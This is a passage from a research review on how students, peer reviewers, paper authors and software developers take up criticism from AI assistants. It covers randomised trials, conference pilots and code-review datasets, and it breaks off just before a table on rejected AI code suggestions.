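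Participants gave their ratings after finishing the first brief, so they had already benefited, but they had no way of knowing that their briefs were better than other people's. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment could check their model's performance as they worked, and they reported more improvement in the task with the corrective chatbot. People may be more forgiving of a demanding assistant if they can see that it has helped, though neither experiment varied whether they could see this.

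### Criticism or its manner

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied what the AI told people separately from how warmly it told them. The 804 participants each imagined themselves in one of four disputes, such as a quarrel with relatives, in which Reddit users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that sided with or against them, in either a neutral tone or the warm, casual tone of a close friend. GPT-4o had rewritten each neutral reply in the warm tone while keeping its content the same.

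People whose AI sided with them rated themselves about two points more in the right on the seven-point scale. They also rated the reply as better and said they were more likely to use the AI again. Tone had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. It did affect how moral people thought the AI was, but that effect depended on whether the AI sided with them and was barely significant.

This evidence suggests that people mind the criticism itself and that friendliness does little to soften it. But the warm and neutral replies were both polite, so the experiment can't show whether people would react worse to a contemptuous one. The criticism was also a moral judgement about an imagined dispute, and someone told they treated a relative badly has more to defend than someone told their paragraph is unclear.

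Other evidence suggests that tone matters more. Bo and colleagues' corrective chatbot could be friendly, and in one sample reply it called the student's idea great before correcting it. That may be why it avoided the penalty that Naveed and Fain's brisker objective version received, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. In interviews, one of the students said they would rather have a rude chatbot because they had learned to distrust agreeable ones, while two others said a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. An average effect of tone could hide opposite reactions like these.

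How an assistant offers help also seems to matter when people haven't asked for it at that moment. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports that writers found unprompted support from an AI less intrusive when it was visually unobtrusive and didn't tell them what to do. However, these writers had chosen each AI partner's role and when it could interrupt, so they had already agreed to some interference.

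It is hard to change how an assistant delivers criticism without also changing the content. If the assistant suggests that a student "might consider looking at other towns", the student may not realise that the main argument is in trouble. People could then prefer the gentler wording because it conveyed less of the criticism. Adding praise also changes the content, because praise is itself a judgement of the work.

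An experiment that separated the two would need real essays, each with a serious fault that independent experts had identified. The researchers would randomly vary whether the assistant mentioned that fault and whether it was considerate or blunt. For the bus-lane essay, the four replies might be:

| | Considerate | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentions the main fault** | This may be hard to hear so late in a draft, but the main argument fails, because deaths fell just as fast in towns without bus lanes. | The main argument fails. Deaths fell just as fast in towns without bus lanes. |
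| **Mentions only a minor fault** | It's easy to miss these so late in a draft, but two references need page numbers. | Two references need page numbers. |

If mentioning the main fault lowered the assistant's ratings equally whether the wording was blunt or considerate, people would be objecting to the criticism itself. If ratings fell only with blunt wording, the tone would be the cause. Participants should rate the reply both before and after they revise, to show how much of the drop comes from the extra work. They should also describe in their own words what fault the assistant identified, to check that the considerate wording didn't obscure it.

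The experiment would have to be large. If mentioning the main fault lowers ratings by 0.3 standard deviations on average, researchers would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. They would need about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting that the drop is 0.3 standard deviations larger when the assistant is blunt. This takes four times as many people because it compares two differences, each based on only half of the participants. Naveed and Fain had 200 participants in their policy discussions.

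Ratings wouldn't be enough either, because people can dislike useful criticism, as the trial in Zurich showed. A blunt reply could be the least popular of the four and still lead the most authors to fix the main fault in their essays. Researchers would also need to count those fixes and have graders score the revised essays without knowing which reply each author received.

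## Trials of AI feedback on students' writing

University courses come fairly close to that design. Many already require students to submit a draft, get comments and revise it, so researchers can vary who writes the comments and compare each draft with its revision. This makes students the easiest recipients of AI criticism to study, and they have been studied the most. But students write essays partly to learn, and a better second draft doesn't show that they have learned anything, so some recent trials also test them later without feedback.

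### AI feedback compared with a teacher's

Better feedback doesn't always lead to better essays. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, Farrokhnia, Latifi and colleagues (2026) had 70 graduate students write and revise an argumentative essay. They randomly assigned each student to feedback from a teacher, an AI with a simple prompt, or an AI prompted to reason step by step. They scored both the feedback and the essays with a rubric based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from its evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

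The step-by-step prompt produced better feedback than either the simple prompt or the teacher, but it didn't improve the essays significantly more. Farrokhnia and colleagues conclude that how students use feedback matters as much as its quality. They suggest that teachers should help students interpret and apply an AI's comments.

Or the rubric may have overrated the AI's feedback. Comments that cover every part of an argument would score well, but a teacher who points out only the worst fault might help just as much. The experiment was also small, with about 23 students in each group. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the better feedback.

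*Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026) also found similar gains from teachers' and AI feedback. At the University of Padua, 238 trainee primary teachers designed teaching projects in 47 groups. Each group received feedback from either two instructors, OpenAI's o4-mini or DeepSeek's R1, and didn't know which. The average project score rose from 23.8 to 27.7 out of 30. Final scores averaged 27.4 after the instructors' feedback, 27.7 after o4-mini's and 28.0 after R1's.

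Grion and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of less than one point as unimportant, and by that standard o4-mini's feedback was equivalent to the instructors'. But 91% of the groups scored at least 27 after revising, which left little room for one source of feedback to do better than another. The improvements from first to final version varied more, and are compatible with the instructors' feedback adding anywhere from 5 points more than o4-mini's to 4.5 points less.

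Every group in Padua got feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from working on the project again. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* reports a randomised trial that included a group without feedback. First-year students who got AI feedback on an argumentative essay revised it about as well as those who got a teacher's feedback, and better than those who got none. The two groups that got feedback found it about equally useful. The teacher's feedback did more for students' intrinsic motivation, apparently because it made them feel more connected to another person.

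Combining older studies doesn't settle whether AI or human feedback is better. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 studies comparing the two, with 4,813 students. Students who got AI feedback performed 0.25 standard deviations better on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. But the interval includes both a small disadvantage and a considerable advantage for AI feedback, so the result isn't good evidence that the two are equal.

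Students' opinions favoured human feedback by 0.20 standard deviations, but that estimate was even less certain. Results also varied between studies, and chance accounted for only about 5% of the variation among those on language and writing. The rest presumably reflects differences in the AI systems, the tasks and the people the systems were compared with, so a teacher can't infer much about a particular course from the average.

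### Teaching assistants between the AI and the student

AI feedback is sometimes wrong, which is one argument for having a person check it. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, cite a study in which students who didn't know the source rejected more than 40% of an AI's comments on their academic writing, but less than 20% of their instructors'. Lu and colleagues built FeedbackWriter, a system that shows AI suggestions to teaching assistants rather than to students. In early 2025 they tested it with 354 students and 11 assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For one of the two essays, students had to find a market failure in the news, explain it and propose a solution.

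Lu and colleagues randomly assigned each teaching assistant's class to an AI or control condition for the first essay and swapped the conditions for the second. In the AI condition, GPT-4o went through a detailed rubric. For each item, it picked out the relevant sentences of the essay, judged whether they met the requirement, and drafted a comment. It was instructed to ask guiding questions rather than reveal the answer. The teaching assistant could then use the AI's draft, use a stock comment from an earlier semester, or write something new. In the control condition, teaching assistants had the same rubric and stock comments but no AI.

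With FeedbackWriter, the average essay score rose from 47% to 69% of the available marks, compared with 50% to 67% without it. After adjusting for first drafts and for differences between students and between assistants, Lu and colleagues estimate an advantage of 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items corrected. They report this as 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. The raw improvements suggest a smaller effect, between 0.3 and 0.4.

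The scoring may also have favoured the AI, because GPT-4o marked the essays using the same procedure it had used to identify what was missing from them. If it wrongly marked something as missing, that error could prompt an unnecessary comment and then raise the student's score for acting on it. GPT-4o's judgements matched a human expert's in 84.6% of 2,100 cases, which is good but leaves room for such errors.

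About half of the comments the assistants sent began as AI drafts, and the assistants overruled 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a requirement. They were especially useful when a student had nearly got something right. One student described two kinds of milk as "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's general question could have left the student thinking the essay already covered the point, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood an entire concept, assistants sometimes replaced several of the AI's comments with one about the underlying mistake.

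The AI also led the assistants to comment more. On first drafts of the first essay, they averaged 10.5 comments with FeedbackWriter and 6.6 without it, and on the second essay 15.1 and 7.5. This may explain much of the improvement. The revised essay scored about half a percentage point higher for each additional critical comment an assistant took from the AI, but taking more of the AI's praise made no detectable difference. The number of comments wasn't randomly assigned, but the pattern fits Kluger and DeNisi's finding that praise adds little.

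Many of the AI's comments reached students unedited, but only after an assistant had chosen to use them. No group got the AI's comments without this check, so the trial can't show how much the assistants' involvement helped. This matters because assistants spent about as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it. The comments also reached students under the assistants' names, which may have prevented the loss of trust that an AI label caused among the call-centre employees.

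### Surface corrections and criticism of the argument

Surface corrections change a text's wording, grammar, punctuation or formatting. Substantive criticism concerns its claims, evidence or reasoning, or alternative explanations it should consider. In the bus-lane essay, changing "less deaths" to "fewer deaths" is a surface correction, while dealing with the neighbouring towns is a substantive change.

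Students seem to use AI feedback more for surface corrections than for developing ideas. Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, followed ten graduate students who wrote a long review paper over eight weeks. They relied on the AI for surface edits and for meeting the rubric, and on their classmates for developing ideas and making the paper relevant to their field. But the AI commented on their first drafts and the classmates on their second, which may have influenced what they used each for.

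Other evidence supports this. According to *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, earlier research found benefits mainly for language and in the short term, with less consistent results for the quality of arguments. In Zurich, students' arguments improved more after teachers' feedback than after GPT-4's. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, language learners made more revisions when they believed an AI had written the comments, but the extra revisions were largely replacements of text.

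Part of the explanation is probably that students avoid difficult criticism, since correcting a word takes seconds while repairing an argument can take days. But students can only act on the comments they get, and Lu and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to concentrate on grammar and syntax, while experts more often address the ideas.

Suppose an assistant makes 12 surface comments and 3 substantive ones, and a student acts on 6 of the surface comments and 2 of the substantive ones. The student was more likely to act on criticism of the argument, following 67% of the substantive comments and 50% of the surface ones. Researchers who count only the revisions would conclude that the student prefers surface corrections, because these make up three-quarters of the revisions.

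Students make substantive changes when the feedback calls for them. FeedbackWriter's rubric covered economic reasoning rather than prose, so the additional items that students corrected were mostly substantive. Supplying a rubric or asking specifically about the argument should help a student get this kind of criticism from an assistant.

### Whether students learn from the fixes

A student can also improve an essay by pasting in a better sentence from an assistant. This counts as uptake, but the student may not have understood what was wrong with the original. That may not matter to someone complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones, as long as the new sentence is right, but a student who copies it misses much of the point of writing the essay.

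After each revised essay, Lu and colleagues offered students an optional quiz on the economics involved. Students scored 59% on average after getting feedback through FeedbackWriter and 56% in the control condition. This gap is misleading because the second quiz, which was about 35 points harder than the first, made up a larger share of the quizzes taken in the control condition. That alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. After adjusting for this and other differences, Lu and colleagues found no detectable effect on learning, perhaps because a single revision gives students so little practice.

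*Revising with Humans and AI* (Han and Wang, 2026) reports on 109 Chinese students learning English. A class that got AI feedback revised its first essay better than a class that got a teacher's feedback, by 0.96 standard deviations, and its second essay better by 0.58. But when the students then wrote a new story, the teacher's class did better by 0.59.

A third class alternated between the two sources. On the new story, it had the largest deficit, scoring 0.81 standard deviations below the teacher's class. If the teacher's feedback had made the difference, this class should have scored between the other two. Han and Wang used one existing class for each kind of feedback, so the teacher's class may have differed from the others in some way unrelated to feedback.

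Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 48 classes at four universities to four groups. The 1,176 first-year students wrote three short scientific arguments for courses in biology, chemistry or physics, and revised each one after feedback. One group got comments from two classmates, and another got comments from GPT-5. A third group assessed their own drafts before seeing GPT-5's comments. The last group did the same, but also got classmates' comments and wrote a short memo explaining which suggestions they had accepted, modified or rejected.

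In the tenth week, all the students wrote about a new topic under supervision, without AI or internet access. Markers scored each piece of writing from 4 to 16:

| Feedback during the course | Average gain from draft to revision | Average score on later writing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, classmates, GPT-5 and memo | 4.31 | 12.88 |

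Students who went straight to GPT-5's comments improved their drafts by 0.57 points more than those who got only classmates' comments. On the later task, they scored 0.36 points lower (95% confidence interval −0.85 to +0.13). That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that AI feedback harmed their learning, but the interval makes it unlikely that much of their earlier advantage lasted.

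Students who assessed their own drafts before reading GPT-5's comments made more substantive revisions than students who got the comments straight away, and scored 1.15 points higher on the later task. Students who also had classmates' comments and a memo scored slightly higher still, but that difference could be due to chance.

Copying can't fully explain why the benefits of AI feedback faded. Ates set up GPT-5 to suggest revisions but not rewrite students' answers. FeedbackWriter's AI gave students guiding questions, and the feedback in Han and Wang's experiment pointed out problems without correcting them. Students in all three experiments had little to copy, yet the AI's advantage disappeared or reversed in later work.

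Practice at finding faults may matter more. If an assistant lists everything wrong with a draft, the student doesn't have to find the faults, even if they do all the rewriting. Students who assess their own drafts first have to look for faults themselves, and can then compare what they found with the assistant's list. This would explain Ates' results, but so would the extra time and effort self-assessment takes. Ates also had no group that assessed its own drafts without AI feedback, so it isn't clear how much GPT-5 contributed to the better writing later on.

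The economist David Deming reached a similar view after reading 75 studies of AI in education, most of them randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he argues that AI can be an exceptional critic for students who do their own thinking first, but that many students need help to resist letting it think for them. Of the studies, 49 had broadly positive results, 16 mixed or null, and 10 negative. They cover learning and writing with AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about criticism, and these counts don't show how large the benefits were.

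Deming checked whether researchers might be hiding unfavourable results by looking at 14 of the studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance. Nine of these (64%) had positive results, almost the same share as in the full set (65%). This is reassuring, but with only 14 studies the underlying share could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

Advice to think first may suit some students better than others. Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026), in *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, gave 801 secondary-school students either AI feedback or prompts to assess their own writing. AI feedback helped most among students who wrote less well and were less receptive to feedback, while the prompts helped most among stronger writers. Weaker writers may get little from rereading their own work if they can't yet recognise a weak argument.

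But in an exploratory analysis, Ates found that going straight to GPT-5's comments put students at a greater disadvantage on the later task if they started out less skilled at using feedback. The two experiments measured different skills in students of different ages, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, weaker students may gain the most from an assistant's criticism while they have it and lose the most when they have to write without it.

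## AI criticism of researchers' reviews and papers

Researchers are probably less likely than students to act on AI criticism, because they know their subject better and nobody marks them on how they respond. They are also used to criticism from peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An AI can criticise either the papers or the reviews, and the best evidence comes from criticism of reviews.

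### The ICLR trial

Thakkar and colleagues ran their trial on reviews for the 2025 ICLR conference. They wanted reviewers to make fewer vague complaints, such as calling a paper "not novel" without naming the earlier work it resembles. Before reviewing began, they randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would get AI comments. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments. Reviewers knew an AI had written them and were free to ignore them.

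Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the comments in sequence. Two separately read the paper and the review, and each listed passages in the review that were vague, unprofessional, or asked for something already in the paper. A third merged the lists. A fourth checked the comments against the paper and deleted any that were superficial, nitpicking or only praise, and the fifth put the rest into a standard format. The instructions included the line "We do NOT want to annoy reviewers with unnecessary feedback!" Automated tests then checked, for example, that a comment didn't just repeat what the reviewer had written. If the comments failed twice, the reviewer received none of them.

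This filtering kept the lists short, at an average of 3.7 comments per review. By contrast, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a tool for authors that typically made four to six points on each of 15 questions, or 60 to 90 points per paper. The ICLR comments were also mild. The models were allowed to point out that a reviewer had overlooked something only if they were certain and could quote the relevant passage, so they rarely did. Most comments asked for more detail, which is easier for reviewers to accept than being told they misread the paper.

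The net uptake of about 17 percentage points leaves out the 3,521 reviews that were assigned to the tool but got no comments. The system classified 2,692 of these as needing none, and the comments on the other 829 failed the tests. Nobody knows which control reviews would also have received no comments, so they can't be left out to match.

The size of the resulting error depends on how often reviewers would have updated those 3,521 reviews without comments. If they would have updated them as often as other reviews, 17 points is correct. If they would never have updated them, the update rate among the comparable controls must have been 11.1%, rather than the 9.4% among all controls, and net uptake was about 15 points. The true figure could also be slightly above 17, if people who write good reviews revise them more often than other reviewers do. In any case, the comments clearly caused many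 reviewers to revise.

### Whether the reviews improved

Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers incorporated 12,222 (17.5%) of the 69,836 AI comments on their reviews. To make this estimate, they used a language model to compare the reviews before and after the feedback. The model's results matched human judgements for 92% of 222 test comments.

Incorporating a comment could involve a lot of thought or almost none. One reviewer had objected that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. Prompted by an AI comment to explain why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had gone beyond the assumption and explained what the authors could learn from them. Another reviewer pasted in the AI's two suggested questions for the authors. Both revisions count equally towards the 12,222 incorporated comments.

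Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of them. However, the pairs came only from reviewers who had received three or four comments and incorporated more than 60% of them. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length strongly biases people who judge reviews. No one rated the revisions that reviewers in the control group made without AI comments, so it isn't clear that the comments led to better revisions than reviewers would make by themselves.

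The comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable, but they show smaller effects. Assigning a review to the tool lengthened the review by 14 words on average and the authors' replies by 48 words, or 6%, perhaps because the authors had clearer points to answer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to the tool and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

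### Discounting or a sensible use of time

Reviewers used 17.5% of the comments, but only 23.6% of reviewers used any, and those who did used 2.7 on average. With an independent 17.5% chance of each comment being used, about half of the reviewers would have used at least one. Most reviewers therefore seem to have decided first whether to reopen the review at all, and those who reopened it took most of the advice. So the low uptake may not mean that reviewers found most of the comments unconvincing. Uptake also varied little by subject, from 14% for comments about figures and formatting to 18% for comments about proofs or missing analyses.

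Chen and colleagues' nine interviews with ICLR reviewers support this interpretation. One reviewer compared the tool to a critic and said, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." This may also explain why, in their survey, fewer reviewers said they had revised than said they had considered it.

Those who did revise mostly polished their reviews. Of the nineteen who described their changes, nine added explanations or examples, six clarified their wording and five gave the authors more concrete advice. One said that the language had changed "but not my decisions". Several interviewees acknowledged such improvements but didn't find the tool very useful. Chen and colleagues explain that reviewers see their real job as judging a paper's originality and rigour, and would rather have help with that than with phrasing.

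The other reviewers may have ignored the comments without discounting them. A reviewer who agrees with a comment but has three more papers to review may be making a sensible decision about time. Reviewers are volunteers, and a clearer review mainly benefits the authors. Since the tool mostly asked for elaboration and had no detectable effect on which papers were accepted, leaving a review unchanged was often defensible. But a vague review can be a considerable burden on authors if they have to guess which experiment would satisfy the reviewer.

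Some reviewers probably discounted the AI's advice. One interviewee trusted their own review over anything the AI suggested, and more experienced reviewers in the survey were less likely to report revising (a correlation of −0.30). This correlation fits the idea that experts accept too little advice, but their reviews may also have needed less work. Chen and colleagues tested several other background factors, so the correlation could also be due to chance. To settle the question, researchers would need to have independent experts judge the ignored comments and ask reviewers whether they had agreed with them.

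### Deadlines

Reviewers were less likely to update reviews they had submitted near or after the 4 November deadline. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that people who submit early are better organised and more engaged. Submission times weren't random, so the deadline itself may have had little effect.

Reviewers could edit their reviews until 12 November, so even someone who submitted on the day of the deadline had eight days to add a sentence or two. Lack of time therefore can't be the whole explanation. But people often turn to other work once they have met a deadline, and may see revision as reopening a finished job. Early reviewers also had more days to return to their reviews. Most reviews came in two or three days before the deadline, so many people received the tool's feedback just as they were finishing.

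Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether comments arrive while people are still drafting or after they submit. Chen and colleagues recommend offering help earlier. But earlier help might influence reviewers before they have formed their own opinion of the paper.

### What authors say about AI criticism

Authors have more reason than reviewers to act on criticism, because doing so could help get their paper accepted. Early research mostly asked authors what they thought of the criticism. Thakkar and colleagues summarise a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which 308 researchers from 110 institutions received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. Researchers who had ever had a careless reviewer could agree with the second statement without thinking highly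 of GPT-4.

A much larger project also collected only opinions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, another large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. These reviews gave no score and didn't replace any human reviewers. Of survey respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers had missed, and 37.6% disagreed.

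The survey couldn't show what authors went on to change, because they received it with the rejection of their paper or at the start of the period for replying to reviewers, before most could have revised much. Biswas and colleagues asked the conference's reviewers and senior committee members whether the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and only 13.8% said it had. Here the AI was criticising someone else's work, but the result again shows that people can find criticism useful without changing their minds.

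### What authors say they changed

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private criticism before they submit. It divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and combines the results into one report. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, surveyed authors who had used it before submitting to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, or ICML, a machine-learning conference:

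| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found it mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Reported a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of it | not reported | 31% |

The last two rows are more informative than the first because they describe substantial work. One STOC author said the tool had found an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Fixing it took seven or eight pages of new or rewritten material. The authors might have found some of these errors without the tool, but probably not that one before the deadline.

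The figures for helpfulness are also uncertain. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 73.3% of 869 ICML respondents, or about 637 people, found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The table gives 90.7% of 733, or about 665 people. A smaller sample from the same survey can't contain more satisfied people, so one of the figures probably also counts a less positive answer.

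Authors who responded may also have been unusually pleased or diligent. The 869 responses came from a programme that covered about 4,500 papers. If none of the other authors ran new experiments, the true share would be about 6% rather than 31%. In the retrospective, the 35.4% refers only to ICML authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only to those whose papers contained experiments.

At STOC, over 40% of respondents did not describe the feedback as mostly factual, but nearly all found it helpful. This makes sense if false alarms are quick to dismiss and missing a real error has serious consequences. An author might gladly check nine mistaken objections to find one fatal flaw in a proof, but would have little reason to read criticism of minor points if nine in ten objections were mistaken.

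Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, write that the researchers who used the tool were experts who could readily tell helpful comments from false ones. That is plausible for most of them, but a survey of those researchers is a poor way to detect whether they accepted comments they should have rejected, because someone who needlessly rewrites a correct proof may report the change as an improvement.

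Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in proofs or equations. It found 89.7% of the errors, compared with 55.2% for a single request to the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This version was newer than the one authors had used, and the test didn't count false alarms.

### What authors changed

The best evidence on what authors change comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026). In 2024 they generated AI feedback on papers recently posted to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or alongside formal publication. They chose 15,542 papers at random and emailed their authors a private link to a review, suggested titles and a grammar check. They didn't contact anyone about another 15,478 papers.

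Over the next month, authors who had received the email posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper, compared with 0.039 for those who had not. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only one additional version for every 200 papers. Some authors never opened the email, and others may have made changes that they didn't post within the month, so the feedback may have had more influence than this difference reflects. But any email about a paper might have reminded its authors to upload a correction they had already made. In an exploratory analysis, Wang and colleagues found signs that the extra revisions concerned substance more than language.

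The increase was statistically significant among authors who were outside English-speaking countries, early in their careers or less cited, but not among their counterparts. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where human criticism is scarce. That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report a direct test of the differences between groups, and an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is nearly the same size in both.

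Human reviewers don't always prompt major changes either. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) compared 40 papers before and after peer review and found that reviewers had a limited effect on the papers' content, despite making an average of 28 comments in the first round. Authors can answer many of those comments by adding a sentence or writing an explanation to the editor.

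Even so, one additional version per 200 papers is far below the 31% of ICML respondents who said they had run new experiments. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a measured effect, while the second relies on the recollections of people who chose to answer a survey. The ICML authors had also asked for criticism and got it within days of a deadline they cared about. The arXiv authors received an unexpected email one to five months after posting their papers, when many had presumably moved on. Authors may therefore be more likely to revise their work when a deadline is approaching than after it has passed.

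Conferences are well placed to find out how much each of these differences matters. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered Google's tool to their authors. If a conference gave early access to a random half of the authors who requested it, researchers could compare both groups' drafts with the papers they submitted. Both groups would have wanted criticism and faced the same deadline, so any difference between them would be due to the tool.

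## What developers do with AI comments on their code

Programmers usually get criticism while they can still change their work, and often without asking for it. In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version. In code review, other people read the change and comment on particular lines. The programmer can reply, revise the code or leave it unchanged until somebody merges the pull request or closes it without merging.

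Many teams now also have an AI tool comment on their code, often on every pull request. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keeps each comment, the lines it refers to and every later version of those lines. Anyone can read these records for a public project, so researchers can compare the code before and after hundreds of thousands of criticisms.

### How often comments lead to changes

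In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Some comments contained replacement code that developers could apply directly. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 such suggestions from AI tools and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people.

The gap was almost as wide for suggestions about defects (16.7% compared with 53.7%) as for improvements to working code (16.8% compared with 59.2%), so the subject of the comments doesn't explain it. But AI tools supplied replacement code in 57% of the conversations they started, while people did so in 21%. Writing replacement code takes a person some effort, so human reviewers may do it mainly when they expect the author to want it.

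Zhong and colleagues also counted related changes after comments of any kind on human-written code. These changes followed without further discussion in 24.5% of conversations started by AI tools and 47.6% of those started by people. By this count, developers acted on human comments about twice as often as on AI comments, rather than over three times as often.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, found a much wider gap between human and AI comments, with mostly older tools. They collected more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI tools, then compared 4,486 English comments from the four most popular tools with 1,166 human comments from the same projects and periods. They used one language model to assess whether each comment made a specific suggestion and another to assess whether later changes to the file carried it out. Developers acted on 60.0%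 of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

Many of the AI comments made no specific suggestion, including about 40% of those from ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used tool. One frequent comment was "Without more context, it is difficult to provide further suggestions". But the gap between AI and human comments is just as wide when vague comments are excluded. Authors acted on about 9% of the remaining AI comments and 79% of the remaining human ones.

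Human reviewers also have more power than AI tools over whether code is merged. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests from a collection of AI-written code. When AI tools were the only reviewers, they commented but never formally approved a pull request or requested changes. An author can often merge without answering such a comment, but a colleague who objects may be able to block the merge. Human reviewers' greater authority, rather than better advice, may therefore explain part of the gap.

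Chowdhury and colleagues also found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. People may not bother to review changes that look unpromising, so this difference doesn't show that AI comments lead developers to abandon their work.

### Reasons for rejecting AI comments

Developers sometimes explain why they reject an AI's comment. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 projects. They labelled 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, referred 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%.

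These percentages cover only the 31,073 of 332,693 comments that received a reply. Of all the comments, 3.4% had a recorded acceptance and 5.3% a recorded rejection. Developers may have fixed many of the faults raised in the other comments without replying. If people feel more need to explain a refusal than a fix, the replies overstate how often they reject comments. The labels are also based on what developers wrote, so "fixed in new commit" counted as acceptance whether or not the new code solved the problem.

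Lin and colleagues sorted the 17,500 rejections by reason:

| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The fault did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had deliberately chosen a less polished solution | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The comment went beyond the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the point, or was doing so | 4.7% |

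In one case, CodeRabbit flagged that a program might keep loading new pages forever. The developer replied that the loop would stop because the server determined whether there was another page. In another, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling, and the developer replied that they didn't want any in a prototype.

If the developers were right, 58% of the rejections were justified because the comment was wrong, redundant or out of scope. The developer with the prototype also took the criticism seriously, since they considered it and had a reason to reject it. Developers seem most likely to have discounted criticism when they cited their own preferences, although preferring familiar, readable code can also be a good reason to reject a comment.

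Developers may also have been wrong when they called a comment a false alarm, and nobody independently tested the disputed code. But some of CodeRabbit's mistakes were obvious. It once warned that a program used two names without importing them, when the developer had already deleted the function that used them. Lin and colleagues attribute 43.4% of the false alarms to misreading the code under review, and almost as many to misunderstanding how the wider system worked.

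The share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, or roughly 12.5 points in total. Over that time, a smaller share of the rejected comments were invalid, and more of them conflicted with developers' intentions and preferences. A better model may find more real faults but still miss that a team wants a quick prototype.

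A refusal can also improve the next suggestion. In one case from Sun and colleagues, CodeRabbit proposed testing that a reduced set of measurements kept exactly the same start and end times as the original. The developer refused, explaining that rounding would make the test fail. CodeRabbit then suggested allowing a difference of up to 0.02 seconds, which the developer adopted. Such exchanges are uncommon, since 85% to 87% of the conversations that AI tools started in Zhong and colleagues' data ended without a reply.

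### How much of the gap is discounting

Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted, and many were wrong or had led to a different fix. That sample could be a starting point for estimating how much of the gap is due to discounting.

Suppose the sample represented all the AI suggestions that authors did not adopt, which were 83.4% of the total. Multiplying each share by 0.834 gives the right-hand column:

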